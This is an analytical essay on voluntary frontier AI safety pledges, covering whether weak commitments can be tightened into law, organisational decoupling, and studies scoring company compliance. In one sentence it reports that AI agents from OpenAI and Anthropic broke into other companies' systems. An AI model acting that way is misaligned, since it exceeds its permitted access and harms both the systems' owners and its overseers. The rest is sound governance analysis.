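# Securing weak AI safety commitments now in the hope of enforcing them later

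## The strategy and the pledges it starts from

A voluntary commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that no law requires a company to make and that carries no penalty of its own if broken. The pledges discussed here concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the severe harms such models might cause or help people cause, such as biological attacks or break-ins to computer networks. Companies have made three prominent pledges of this kind to governments: at the White House in July 2023, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and at the White House again on 29 September 2026.

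Many of those who welcomed these promises would have preferred a law, but laws on frontier AI have been slow to arrive, and in some countries it is still unclear whether they will. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts, for example, that the UK hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023 but refrained from regulating the development of frontier models. The government that took office in 2024 promised to close that gap but had not done so a year later. An official or campaigner facing such a delay can take the weak promise that companies are willing to sign today, or refuse it and hold out for a statute, at the risk of ending up with neither.

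The ratchet strategy is to accept a weak promise now with the aim of making it stricter and enforceable later. It has four steps. First, companies make a public pledge. Second, outsiders gather evidence of who keeps it, which requires promises specific enough to check and some view of what goes on inside the company. Third, the pledge is attached to law. Either legislators write its content into a statute or regulation (codification), or a regulator or court uses a legal hook, an existing law that can punish a company for breaking a promise it made freely. Fourth, the penalty is made large enough that a company loses more by breaking the promise than by keeping it.

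A ratchet has a catch that stops the wheel from slipping back. The first two steps have no such catch, because a company can withdraw a pledge on its own at any time. Codification adds one, because a company cannot repeal a statute. A legal hook is a weaker catch, since a company can usually still rewrite its promise for the future.

### Adoption for show

Organisation theory has terms for the difference between signing a policy and following it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) proposed that modern organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures to win legitimacy. A society comes to regard certain offices and programmes as marks of a properly run organisation, and an organisation that adopts them gains support and is more likely to survive, whether or not they improve its work. The standard explanation had been that this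 formal structure coordinates the work, but field research kept finding that people broke the rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspection was often too vague to coordinate much.

Meyer and Rowan called these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking the results. Ceremonial adoption means adopting a policy for its appearance, without changing practice. Their examples include safety and pollution programmes. They also noticed a legal motive, since using an accepted technique "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence".

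Following the accepted rules to the letter often gets in the way of efficient work. On this account, organisations cope by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between the formal structure and the daily work. Managers then inspect the work less closely and rely on what Meyer and Rowan call "a logic of confidence and good faith". An AI company might have a safety team, a published policy and a scheduled review meeting, but set its release date in response to a competitor's latest release. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who sign the pledge may never have to discuss it with the people who ship the model.

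The 1977 article presents a theory that relies on other researchers' field studies. It gives a reason to expect gaps but doesn't estimate how wide they are in any one industry.

Policies of this kind also spread. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, traces the argument that the more organisations conform to a myth, the more firmly it takes hold and the more alike the organisations become. Something similar happened around the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford listed the safety documents that companies were releasing for the summit, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and the Frontier AI Safety Framework from G42, an Abu Dhabi company. The similarity of these documents is good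 evidence that a norm had spread among the companies, but much weaker evidence of what their engineers were doing.

The gap between policy and practice can close again through recoupling, in which a policy adopted for show comes to govern what a company does. When that happens, a pledge has some of its intended effect before any law exists. Decoupling harms the ratchet strategy most at the second step, because a company that inspects itself lightly has little evidence to show outsiders. If outsiders do manage to document the gap, it can still give legislators a reason to act at the third step.

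### The three texts

How far outsiders can check a pledge depends a good deal on its wording, so the table sets the three texts side by side. It draws on the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). For the Seoul text, it uses the copy in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI governance documents. For the 2026 accord, it uses the long quotations in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*.

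| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Content | Eight commitments, from adversarial testing to labels for AI-generated media | A published safety framework with risk thresholds, and a promise to stop if risks stay above them | Four layers of controls and audits |
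| Operative verbs | "commit to" and "will", with some softer ones ("work toward", "prioritize") | "undertake", "will", "commit not to" | "believe" and "should"; "will" for regular meetings; "are committed to" in the closing lines |
| Deadline | None; the companies made the commitments "immediately" | Framework due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| Verifier | None for compliance; outside experts help to test models | None required; each company explains how outsiders take part, "if at all" | An external auditor or evaluator for each company, reporting to a board committee |
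| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Clause on later law | Commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues is in force | None | It "may make sense to codify" the steps "over time" |

The first signatories in 2023 were Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The White House announced eight more that September in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple became the 16th in July 2024. Some of the commitments are fairly concrete. The companies agreed to red-team every major public release within scope, which means having testers attack the model to find out what harm it can do, and to publish a report on each significant new model. To guard against theft, they would limit access to unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to staff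 whose jobs require it. Other commitments are vaguer, such as the eighth, which is to support AI research on problems like climate change and cancer.

The scope clause is ambiguous. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers practically every flagship model released since. If it means the frontier at the time of each release, a company could release a model slightly behind its best rival's and the commitment wouldn't apply. An outsider has to settle which reading is right before showing that a company broke such a commitment.

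The 2023 document comes close to describing the ratchet strategy. The introduction, written in the administration's voice, presents the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The list adds that the companies intend the commitments to "remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This clause is meant to prevent a gap between the commitments and the law, but it is weak. The word "intend" leaves room for a change of mind, and the clause does not specify whose regulations would count or require companies to support such regulations when legislators propose them.

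Ten months later the governments of the UK and South Korea announced the Seoul commitments. The 16 signatories included companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, France and Canada as well as the large American developers. Four more joined in February 2025, just before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. The Seoul text repeats all eight White House items in a single sentence as "current best practices". Each company also agreed to publish a document, now called a frontier safety framework, stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the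 threshold.

That last promise addressed a gap in the White House commitments. In July 2023, Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), that those commitments did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could find something alarming, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking its word. Under the Seoul text it could not, at least on paper, so the wording did get stricter from the first pledge to the second.

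The tightening has limits, because each company still sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", runs its own assessments and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may change its approach if it explains why in public, and it may withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm of disclosure would outweigh the benefit to society. The deadline is the easiest part for an outsider to check, since that only requires knowing whether a company had a framework on its website in February 2025. Twelve companies had published one by December of that year, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models.

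The Seoul text has no clause on later legislation. Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*).

The shortest text, at one page, is the 2026 White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump signed it with six executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Greg Brockman (OpenAI) and Elon Musk (xAI). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Both their companies had signed in 2023 and 2024.

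Its first layer is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. These controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This last requirement was topical because OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work. The third is an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing, and the fourth is an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

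The accord's main weakness is its choice of verbs. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a veteran of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States compares the accord with the agreements that committee negotiates with companies, which by law must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signers write that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The article argues that a government lawyer would strike both words because they make the sentence impossible to falsify, since a company that has done nothing can still believe that it should. The signers use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and set standards. They are firmer in the closing lines, also quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*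 (2026), where they declare that their companies "are committed to doing this". This is the closest the accord comes to promising the four layers, but it sets no date.

The accord creates no offence and no fine for a company that breaks its promise, as Outlook India noted, and Trump himself called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, which in practice leaves each company to find its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine. The signers endorsed codification only "over time", and the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), read this as withholding support for immediate legislation.

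The pledges grew stricter from 2023 to 2024, but the 2026 accord dropped the thresholds, the promise to stop and the duty to publish a framework, and used softer verbs. Unlike the earlier pledges, however, it gives an outside auditor an explicit role and requires a board committee to hear the results. Someone planning how to enforce the pledges later might reasonably prefer a vague pledge with an auditor to a precise one without, depending on what the auditor gets to see and whether anyone outside the company reads the report.

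The government's role also changed. The administration that collected the 2023 pledges said binding rules were the eventual goal. In 2026 the president praised "self-policing", which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) counted among the accord's basic terms. Anyone who wants to tighten the 2026 pledge will get little help from the administration that sponsored it.

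### Early arguments over the pledges

Within days of the first pledge, Ee and O'Brien raised the central question of whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". They left it open, but doubted that the promises would have much force without legislation behind them.

A little algebra shows what hangs on the answer. Suppose a binding law is worth V and the pledge on its own is worth v. Let p be the chance of getting the law if one refuses the pledge, and q the chance if one accepts it. Refusing is then worth pV and accepting is worth v + qV, so accepting is the better choice whenever

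v > (p − q)V.

If the pledge is a building block, q is larger than p and any pledge of some value is worth taking. If it is a blocker, the size of the effect decides. With a law worth ten times as much as the pledge, a pledge that cuts the chance of the law by more than ten percentage points does more harm than good. (The sum leaves out time, and a law that arrives after the damage is worth less than V.)

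In his essay from the Paris summit, Wildeford argues that q is larger. He describes a sequence that begins when a company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the frontier safety frameworks. Governments and companies then agree on broad goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Companies work out how to meet those goals, and the methods that work become industry best practice. If too few companies follow that practice, or if it proves inadequate, legislators write it into binding rules and may add requirements that nobody had volunteered. He cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety standards through their trade associations before regulators built on them.

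He thinks the detour is worthwhile mainly because good rules are hard to write in advance. The harms and the safeguards are both poorly understood, and a badly drafted law can do lasting damage. His example is American environmental reviews that hold up clean-energy projects for years. A voluntary trial shows legislators what works before they make it compulsory. He also expects pledges to have some force in the meantime, because courts consider an industry's normal practice when they decide whether a company was careless, and because a company that publicly backs out invites outrage and government action. He concedes that the risk of outrage and government action exists only while people are paying attention.

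The same essay also gives much of the case against this strategy. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and dropped the promise in 2025. Competition pushes every company the same way. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which all would be better off if all took care, but each gains by cutting corners while its rivals hold back. A pledge with no penalty barely changes those incentives. Other industries also learned from disasters they survived. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, whereas a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to legislate afterwards. AI developers may also not have the decades that aviation had to work out its standards. Wildeford thinks safety rules normally develop in this sequence, but his optimism depends on there being enough time, and he is unsure there will be with AI.

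In its newsletter after the Seoul summit, *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety granted that company frameworks are useful as one layer of defence among several. But it argued that companies can violate them without serious repercussions, that the profit motive will weaken them, and that only binding legal requirements will hold, for instance on the makers and operators of the chips that AI development depends on. Getting companies to adopt such frameworks had been a key goal for some AI safety campaigners, but the Center saw diminishing returns to that work since the White House commitments and did not think it deserved most of the movement's political energy. This second objection applies even if a signed pledge does nothing to block a law, because winning the pledge takes time that could go to raising p.

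In a reply to the newsletter, a reader who had worked on voluntary commitments in other industries agreed that legislation would be much stronger but thought the newsletter underrated the consequences of breaking a promise. A company that breaks one looks untrustworthy to regulators and to its own staff, and it may face claims for deceptive advertising or, if it is publicly traded, for misleading shareholders. A large bureaucracy also finds it hard to dismantle the teams and procedures it has set up to carry out a pledge. The reader also worried that a company that is told its last pledge meant nothing has less reason to sign another. Neither the newsletter nor the reply gave an example of an AI company breaking a pledge, with or without consequences.

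## How a policy adopted for show becomes real practice

To keep up appearances, a company that signs a pledge only for show has to write a policy, pay someone to run it and answer questions about it in public. When the policy later becomes real practice (recoupling), the change tends to start with one of these tasks.

### Staff, outsiders and monitoring

The employee who runs a policy may take it more seriously than the executives who approved it. *Microfoundations of decoupling* (Vo, Culié and Mounoud, 2016) reviews earlier studies of such employees. In some of these studies, employees tried to fulfil a mandate that their superiors had meant to be entirely symbolic, and the organisation ended up implementing the policy in full.

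Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) is a study of budgeting in a post-Communist government agency. Insiders, whom Tilcsik calls "the reformists", closed the gap between the agency's official and actual budgeting. Executives don't have to change their minds for a policy to become real practice, as long as they leave such people in place. An AI company that needs people to run the tests in its frontier safety framework will probably hire those who think the tests matter, since few others have the skills.

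Recoupling can be unpleasant. Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), a study of an urban elementary school, lists "turmoil" alongside recoupling in its subtitle. Meyer and Rowan's theory gives a reason to expect some turmoil. Once managers start to apply a policy that had been a formality, staff lose the freedom that light inspection gave them, and the conflict between the policy and the work becomes obvious. An AI company might go through something similar the first time a safety review delays a launch. A dispute over the delay would be better evidence of recoupling than an annual report that describes no problems.

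People don't always have to believe in a policy to put it into practice. Vo and colleagues also cite Spillane, Parise and Sherer (2011), who found that the leaders of four public elementary schools used organisational routines to tie policy to practice. A routine such as a weekly meeting or a form that needs a signature keeps bringing the policy up, whether or not anyone involved cares about it.

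Studies like these show that recoupling can happen but not how often, because researchers who want to explain a change study places where one occurred. Vo and colleagues complain that researchers had come to portray such employees as either there for show or successful champions of change, with little in between.

People outside the organisation can also help close the gap between policy and practice by quoting a promise back to whoever made it. *Exploring the Institutionalization of Corporate Responsibility* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2015) discusses what the pair and a colleague had earlier called "moral entrapment", in which a company under public scrutiny finds it hard to drop a standard it has put into practice because it would lose legitimacy. The strength of this effect depends on the promise's wording, so a campaigner can do more with the Seoul text than with the 2026 accord.

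Monitoring puts more direct pressure on a company to close the gap between its policy and its practice, because outsiders can see when it isn't following the policy. To avoid embarrassment, the company has to either carry the policy out or give it up. Many scholars of corporate responsibility, whom Haack and Schoeneborn call "transparentists", therefore want as much transparency as possible, as early as possible, with penalties for companies that pretend. Their opponents, the "opacitists", reply that managers need some freedom from scrutiny while they work out what a new policy means in practice, and that a company that expects punishment for falling short may never adopt the policy.

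This disagreement complicates the ratchet strategy, whose second step is to gather evidence of who keeps the pledge. If the opacitists are right, gathering that evidence too early could do harm.

### Opacity first, transparency later

Haack and Schoeneborn try to settle the question with a Markov chain, a model in which things move between a fixed set of states with given probabilities. In each period, every company in an industry is in one of three states: it has not adopted the policy, it has adopted it ceremonially (for show), or it has adopted it substantively, meaning it does what the policy requires. The chance of moving from one state to another depends on the company's current state and on whether the industry is opaque or transparent to outsiders at the time.

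The paper compares industries that are always transparent, always opaque, transparent and then opaque, or opaque and then transparent. Under certain conditions, adoption is most substantive in industries that start opaque and later become transparent.

The next table illustrates the reason with invented probabilities. Each is the chance that a company makes a particular move in one period. Otherwise the company stays where it is.

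| Move | Under opacity | Under transparency |
|---|---|---|
| No adoption to ceremonial | 40% | 0% |
| No adoption to substantive | 5% | 5% |
| Ceremonial to no adoption | 0% | 20% |
| Ceremonial to substantive | 5% | 30% |
| Substantive to ceremonial | 20% | 0% |
| Substantive to no adoption | 0% | 5% |

When outsiders can't see whether companies follow their policies, signing takes little effort and many companies do it. Few of them go on to do the work, and some that were doing it stop, since nobody would notice. When outsiders can see, pretending is pointless, so a company that has no policy either takes on the demanding work of real practice straight away or stays out. A company already caught pretending must either start the work or withdraw, and it is somewhat more likely to start.

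Suppose the model runs twice for eight periods, each time starting with 100 companies that have not adopted the policy. In the first run, the industry is transparent throughout. In the second, it is opaque for four periods and then transparent for four.

| Period | Transparent throughout: substantive | Opaque, then transparent: ceremonial | Opaque, then transparent: substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
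| 1 | 5 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 61 | 9 |
| 3 | 14 | 72 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 77 | 14 |
| 5 | 20 | 39 | 37 |
| 6 | 23 | 19 | 48 |
| 7 | 26 | 10 | 53 |
| 8 | 28 | 5 | 55 |

After four periods, the opaque industry has 91 companies with a policy, but only 14 carry it out. In the fifth period, outsiders can see what companies do, and 30% of the 77 that had adopted a policy only for show, about 23 companies, start carrying it out. Together with the 13 or so earlier adopters who continue and the odd newcomer, they bring the total to 37. The transparent industry has only 20 at that point, because it never accumulated companies that could be embarrassed into following a policy they had adopted for show. An industry that stays opaque for all eight periods ends with 18 companies carrying out their policy, and one that goes from transparent to opaque ends with 19.

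The advantage in this example is speed. Both industries would eventually settle at 50 substantive adopters if they stayed transparent, because the same probabilities would govern them and their starting points would gradually stop mattering. The timing of the switch also involves a trade-off. Making the industry transparent after one opaque period gives 32 substantive adopters by period four, compared with 14 for the industry that is still opaque at that point. By period eight, however, it gives only 40, compared with 55 for the other industry. An early switch therefore suits someone who needs results soon.

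Haack and Schoeneborn found that opacity followed by transparency does best when two conditions hold. Companies must be unlikely to jump straight from no adoption to substantive adoption, and substantive adoption must be stable once outsiders can see it. Changing the invented numbers shows what happens otherwise:

- Suppose the direct jump is easy, with a 25% chance per period in both regimes. Transparency throughout then wins by 79 companies to 73, and the opaque phase merely gave companies the option of pretending.
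- Suppose 30% of substantive adopters give up in each transparent period. The industry that began opaque reaches 36 in period six, but has slipped to 29 by period eight and is on its way down to 14.
- Suppose exposed pretenders mostly walk away, with 48% dropping the policy in each period and 2% starting the work. The opaque start then loses by 23 to 28.

The third variation needs care, because Haack and Schoeneborn report that their result can hold even when transparency turns very few pretenders into practitioners. This can happen if enough companies learn to do the work during the opaque periods, so that transparency only has to keep them doing it. Suppose that 15% of pretenders, rather than 5%, start the work in each opaque period. Even if transparency then converts only 2% of the rest, the opaque start still comes out ahead, 32 to 28.

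A fuller version of the theory, *A bait-and-switch model of corporate social responsibility* (Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn, 2021), adds a condition about motive. The bait is letting companies sign ceremonially, and the switch is the later move to transparency. This works if the companies that sign ceremonially are hypocritical rather than opportunistic. Roughly, a hypocrite professes a standard that it doesn't yet live up to and might be shamed into meeting, while an opportunist wants the benefit of signing and will leave once it has to meet the standard. It is a serious practical problem that an outsider can't easily tell the two apart in advance, because the advice for one is the reverse of the advice for the other.

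In the model, someone must also end the opacity. *Why Transparency May Not Be Best in Facilitating Corporate responsibility* (Schoeneborn and Haack, 2017) allows for a change in regulation or pressure from within the industry. An earlier version, *Exploring the Dynamics of Decoupling and Recoupling in Corporate Responsibility Standardization* (Haack, Martignoni and Schoeneborn, 2013), focuses on pressure from within. According to a University of Lausanne summary of the research (2016), this pressure would come from the companies that have paid for real practice. When every company in an industry claims to be responsible, outsiders can't tell which ones are, so these companies get no credit and start to press for disclosure rules that would expose the rest.

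This is the least secure part of the argument, though it appeals to anyone pursuing the ratchet strategy because it gives the more careful AI companies a commercial reason to want outside auditors. A company that has done the work gains from exposing its rivals only if customers or officials reward it for the difference and it is confident of passing the inspection itself. If no such coalition forms, the industry stays opaque, and in the example it ends up with fewer substantive adopters than if it had been transparent from the start.

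Haack and Schoeneborn advise campaigners to go easy on hypocrisy in the early stages. They write that activists "should not unconditionally criticize or punish organizations for decoupling", and should let ceremonial adoption build up to a critical mass first. They accept that such adoption does damage in the meantime.

The model counts adopters but not the harm done while companies only pretend to comply. How serious that harm is depends on what the policy covers. Four lost periods of office recycling do little damage, but an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon might cause harm during the opaque phase that no later rise in the number of adopters would undo. A legislator who saw the 91 signatures in period four could also wrongly conclude that the problem was under control.

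The model's use of industry shares also makes more sense for 100 companies than for the six that signed the 2026 accord. With so few, one company's withdrawal could undo the average result and tempt the others to follow. The model leaves out this imitation because its probabilities don't depend on what rivals do, except that companies collectively bring about the switch.

Haack and Schoeneborn also acknowledge that they treat adoption as a single immediate decision, when a real company might implement a policy gradually, and that their assumptions about the probabilities need more evidence. "Substantive" means only that a company follows the policy, so an AI developer could meet that standard by running every test in its framework and still miss a dangerous capability because the tests were poor. This risk is highest in fields where nobody yet understands well which practices produce which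 results.

The United Nations Global Compact is a natural test of the bait-and-switch theory. Companies join by pledging to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It is easy to join and cannot enforce compliance, so critics think it attracts poor performers who want a better reputation. Its defenders see it as a place to learn, especially for organisations with few resources. Under that theory, critics and defenders could both be right at different times, with companies joining for show and then improving as outsiders learn more about them.

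Testing these views requires evidence of what members do after joining. The number of members doesn't help, because many companies would join under either view. If the theory is right, companies that joined for show should improve as disclosure increases, and by more than similar companies that never joined. If the critics are right, these companies should leave or change little. The same test would apply to signatories of the AI pledges once auditors have been in place for a while.

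### A façade that lasted

According to the model, an industry can keep a policy only for show for a long time and later put it into practice. The company that Vo and colleagues studied never moved beyond keeping its policy for show.

The company was a multinational with 200 plants and 40,000 employees. In 2001 it made an acquisition that helped double its size, and it wanted to assure financial analysts that it could manage the transition. A prestigious consulting firm recommended knowledge management, a fashionable set of tools and practices for getting employees to record and share what they know. The company officially adopted it in 2002. Top managers told staff that it was a strategic tool for improving performance, but they also decided that it had to be cheap and should not change much.

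They appointed a chief knowledge officer and 14 knowledge managers, most of them in regional units and several part-time. The main tools were two online portals, one for technical staff and one for everyone else. Employees were supposed to post documents there and use those of their colleagues, but few did.

One of the researchers joined the team as a participant observer from 2004 to 2008, spending a day there every two weeks. She sat in on meetings, visited plants to see whether anyone used the portals, and interviewed top managers and other employees. At the end she held long interviews with seven knowledge managers, chosen because they were the most committed to the programme. If committed staff are enough to turn a policy adopted for show into real practice, these seven should have managed it.

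Two of those who failed, whom the study calls Alex and Tom, believed in the programme and did their best to carry it out as instructed. Tom travelled from plant to plant giving training. Alex, who had been there for three years, went to meetings to persuade technical experts to contribute documents, and some of those experts had been there for twenty-five years. Neither man had the authority to make anyone comply. Alex had a nervous breakdown and spent time in hospital, and both men eventually quit.

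Carol and Helen did better by changing the job. They treated plant staff as customers, found out what the staff wanted from the portal, and advertised the portal to them. Visits went up, their managers were pleased, and both women enjoyed the recognition. But neither was sure whether employees were sharing any more knowledge than before. This result should worry anyone who plans to judge AI companies by the number of safety tests they run or the length of the reports they publish. A capable employee under pressure to show progress will find a number they can raise, and that number may have little to do with the policy's purpose.

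Mary and Kathy concluded that they were there for show and put in as little time as they could. Christina kept sending emails about portal updates and didn't much mind whether anyone read them. She was the only one of the seven who described having peace of mind.

In 2006 top management abolished the post of chief knowledge officer. Its new priorities were cutting costs and improving security, and knowledge management disappeared from internal communications. But the portals stayed online and the knowledge managers kept their positions.

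One argument in the debate over the Seoul pledges is that a large bureaucracy finds it hard to dismantle the teams it has set up to carry out a promise. In this case the teams survived, but that did nothing for the policy. Keeping the policy for show may even have affected which staff stayed. The two who pushed hardest to make it real left, while those who had made themselves comfortable had less reason to go. In Tilcsik's agency the reformists won, so the presence of believers can't explain why the outcomes differed. Authority, budget and support from above are more likely explanations, and Alex and his colleagues complained of lacking all three.

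The company is a single case, and knowledge management differs from AI safety in at least one way that favours the AI pledges. The policy was aimed at analysts who wanted reassurance about a merger and had no particular reason to ask years later how many engineers were using the portal. A pledge to a government on a subject that worries the public will get longer scrutiny if the government and the public stay interested.

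But Vo and colleagues also review studies that found the same pattern elsewhere. Lounsbury (2001) studied recycling at American colleges and universities. Some gave the work to employees who already had other jobs and showed little interest in it, and their programmes amounted to a few blue bins scattered around campus. Boiral (2007) found managers who had only a vague idea of the purpose of the standard they were responsible for, and colleagues who saw it as paperwork unrelated to their daily work. An organisation can keep a policy ceremonial without deciding to, by giving it to people who have no time for it.

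### How long it takes

The multinational has the clearest dates. The company abolished the senior post four years after it adopted knowledge management, and after six years employees still hardly used the portals. The policy was for show for at least six years, since it was still for show when the researcher left in 2008. The company had also been encouraging staff to share knowledge, under other names, since the 1990s, so it had been failing to establish the habit since before the official programme began.

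Successful recoupling is harder to date because the periods in Haack and Schoeneborn's model have no fixed length. The model can show which sequence gets ahead, but not how many months or years that takes. If a period in the worked example is a year, the industry that starts opaque trails for four years and takes the lead in the fifth. If a period is three months, it takes the lead early in the second year. The speed of recoupling would depend largely on how often a company gets a real occasion to change its behaviour, such as an annual budget, an outside audit or the release of a new model. An AI developer that ships several models a year has more of these occasions than a manufacturer with a yearly planning round, so it could in principle recouple faster, though it could also use each occasion to comply only for show.

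## Whether AI companies have kept their pledges

Researchers who check AI pledges have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish about themselves. Those sources give a fairly detailed picture of compliance with the 2023 White House commitments and the 2024 Seoul commitments. No comparable check of the September 2026 accord seems to exist yet.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the 2023 pledge. It scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by 31 December 2024. The average score was 52% according to the published abstract and 53% according to the full version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

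The White House text doesn't specify how much a company must do to fulfil a commitment, so the researchers set their own standard. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from a phrase in the text. A company gets one point for an indicator if its own public documents show that it did what the phrase describes, and zero otherwise. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis don't count. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled any disagreements. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship model.

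A company's score on the commitment to secure model weights, for example, depends on three indicators. The company must describe security controls specific to the weights, since general good practice in cloud security doesn't count. It must run a programme to detect insider threats to its AI work, such as an employee who might steal a model. It must also limit access to the weights to staff who need it for their jobs.

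Anthropic scored two points out of three, or 67%. It earned the first point by describing several measures to protect its weights, and the second because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. It missed the third because the policy discusses tools for managing access but doesn't specifically state that they restrict access to model weights. Anthropic may well restrict this access in practice, but companies earn points only for precautions they describe.

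| Company | Protects weights | Detects insider threats | Limits access to weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| Each of the other 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Together the 16 companies earned 8 of the 48 available points, which gives the 17% average in the abstract. The detailed results put the average at 23% because they give Palantir all three points by default, as a company that doesn't develop frontier models. This is the lowest average for any of the eight commitments, but it doesn't mean that 11 companies leave their models unguarded. Some of them hardly develop models, and a company might reasonably keep quiet about its security. Still, since at least one company earned each of the three points, Wang and colleagues think others could disclose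 more without helping thieves.

The overall score weights all 30 indicators equally. Anthropic earned 24 of them, or 80%. Four of the 24 were for labelling AI-generated audio and images, which its models don't produce. The researchers gave companies these points by default where the commitment didn't apply. Half of Palantir's 14 points came from defaults of this kind.

Some other points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and another for describing what their models can do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. A company whose models don't generate audio or images could therefore score 20% with hardly any safety work.

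The companies differed more on the harder indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list, which includes biological weapons and models that copy themselves. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws.

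Vague wording made the scoring harder. One commitment is to "protecting children", and Meta earned that point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers credited any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. The two scorers agreed on 76% of their initial marks. This figure overstates their consistency, because about half of all final marks were positive, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about half the time.

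Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The earlier start probably doesn't explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to do the work. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' businesses were a better fit for the commitments to begin with. Inflection's score also suggests that the kind of company matters more than the date it signed. Inflection signed in July but scored 37%, which is below the September average. The other six July signatories average 74%, and all of them belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading AI developers. Inflection isn't a member.

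A company can also score well despite poor practice. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming, based on its o1 model. A year after the pledge, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, in a week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI may have tested o1 more carefully, but the scoring would have missed a rushed test because it excludes press reports and has no indicator for how long testers get. Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts this kind of decoupling.

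### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their frontier safety frameworks, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN telecommunications agency.

Four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). An early version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes 11 companies, counting xAI, which had published a draft. It is undated, so one or two of the 11 may have missed the deadline, but it is the best available guide to how many met it. Nvidia had been added by December 2025, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 signatories.

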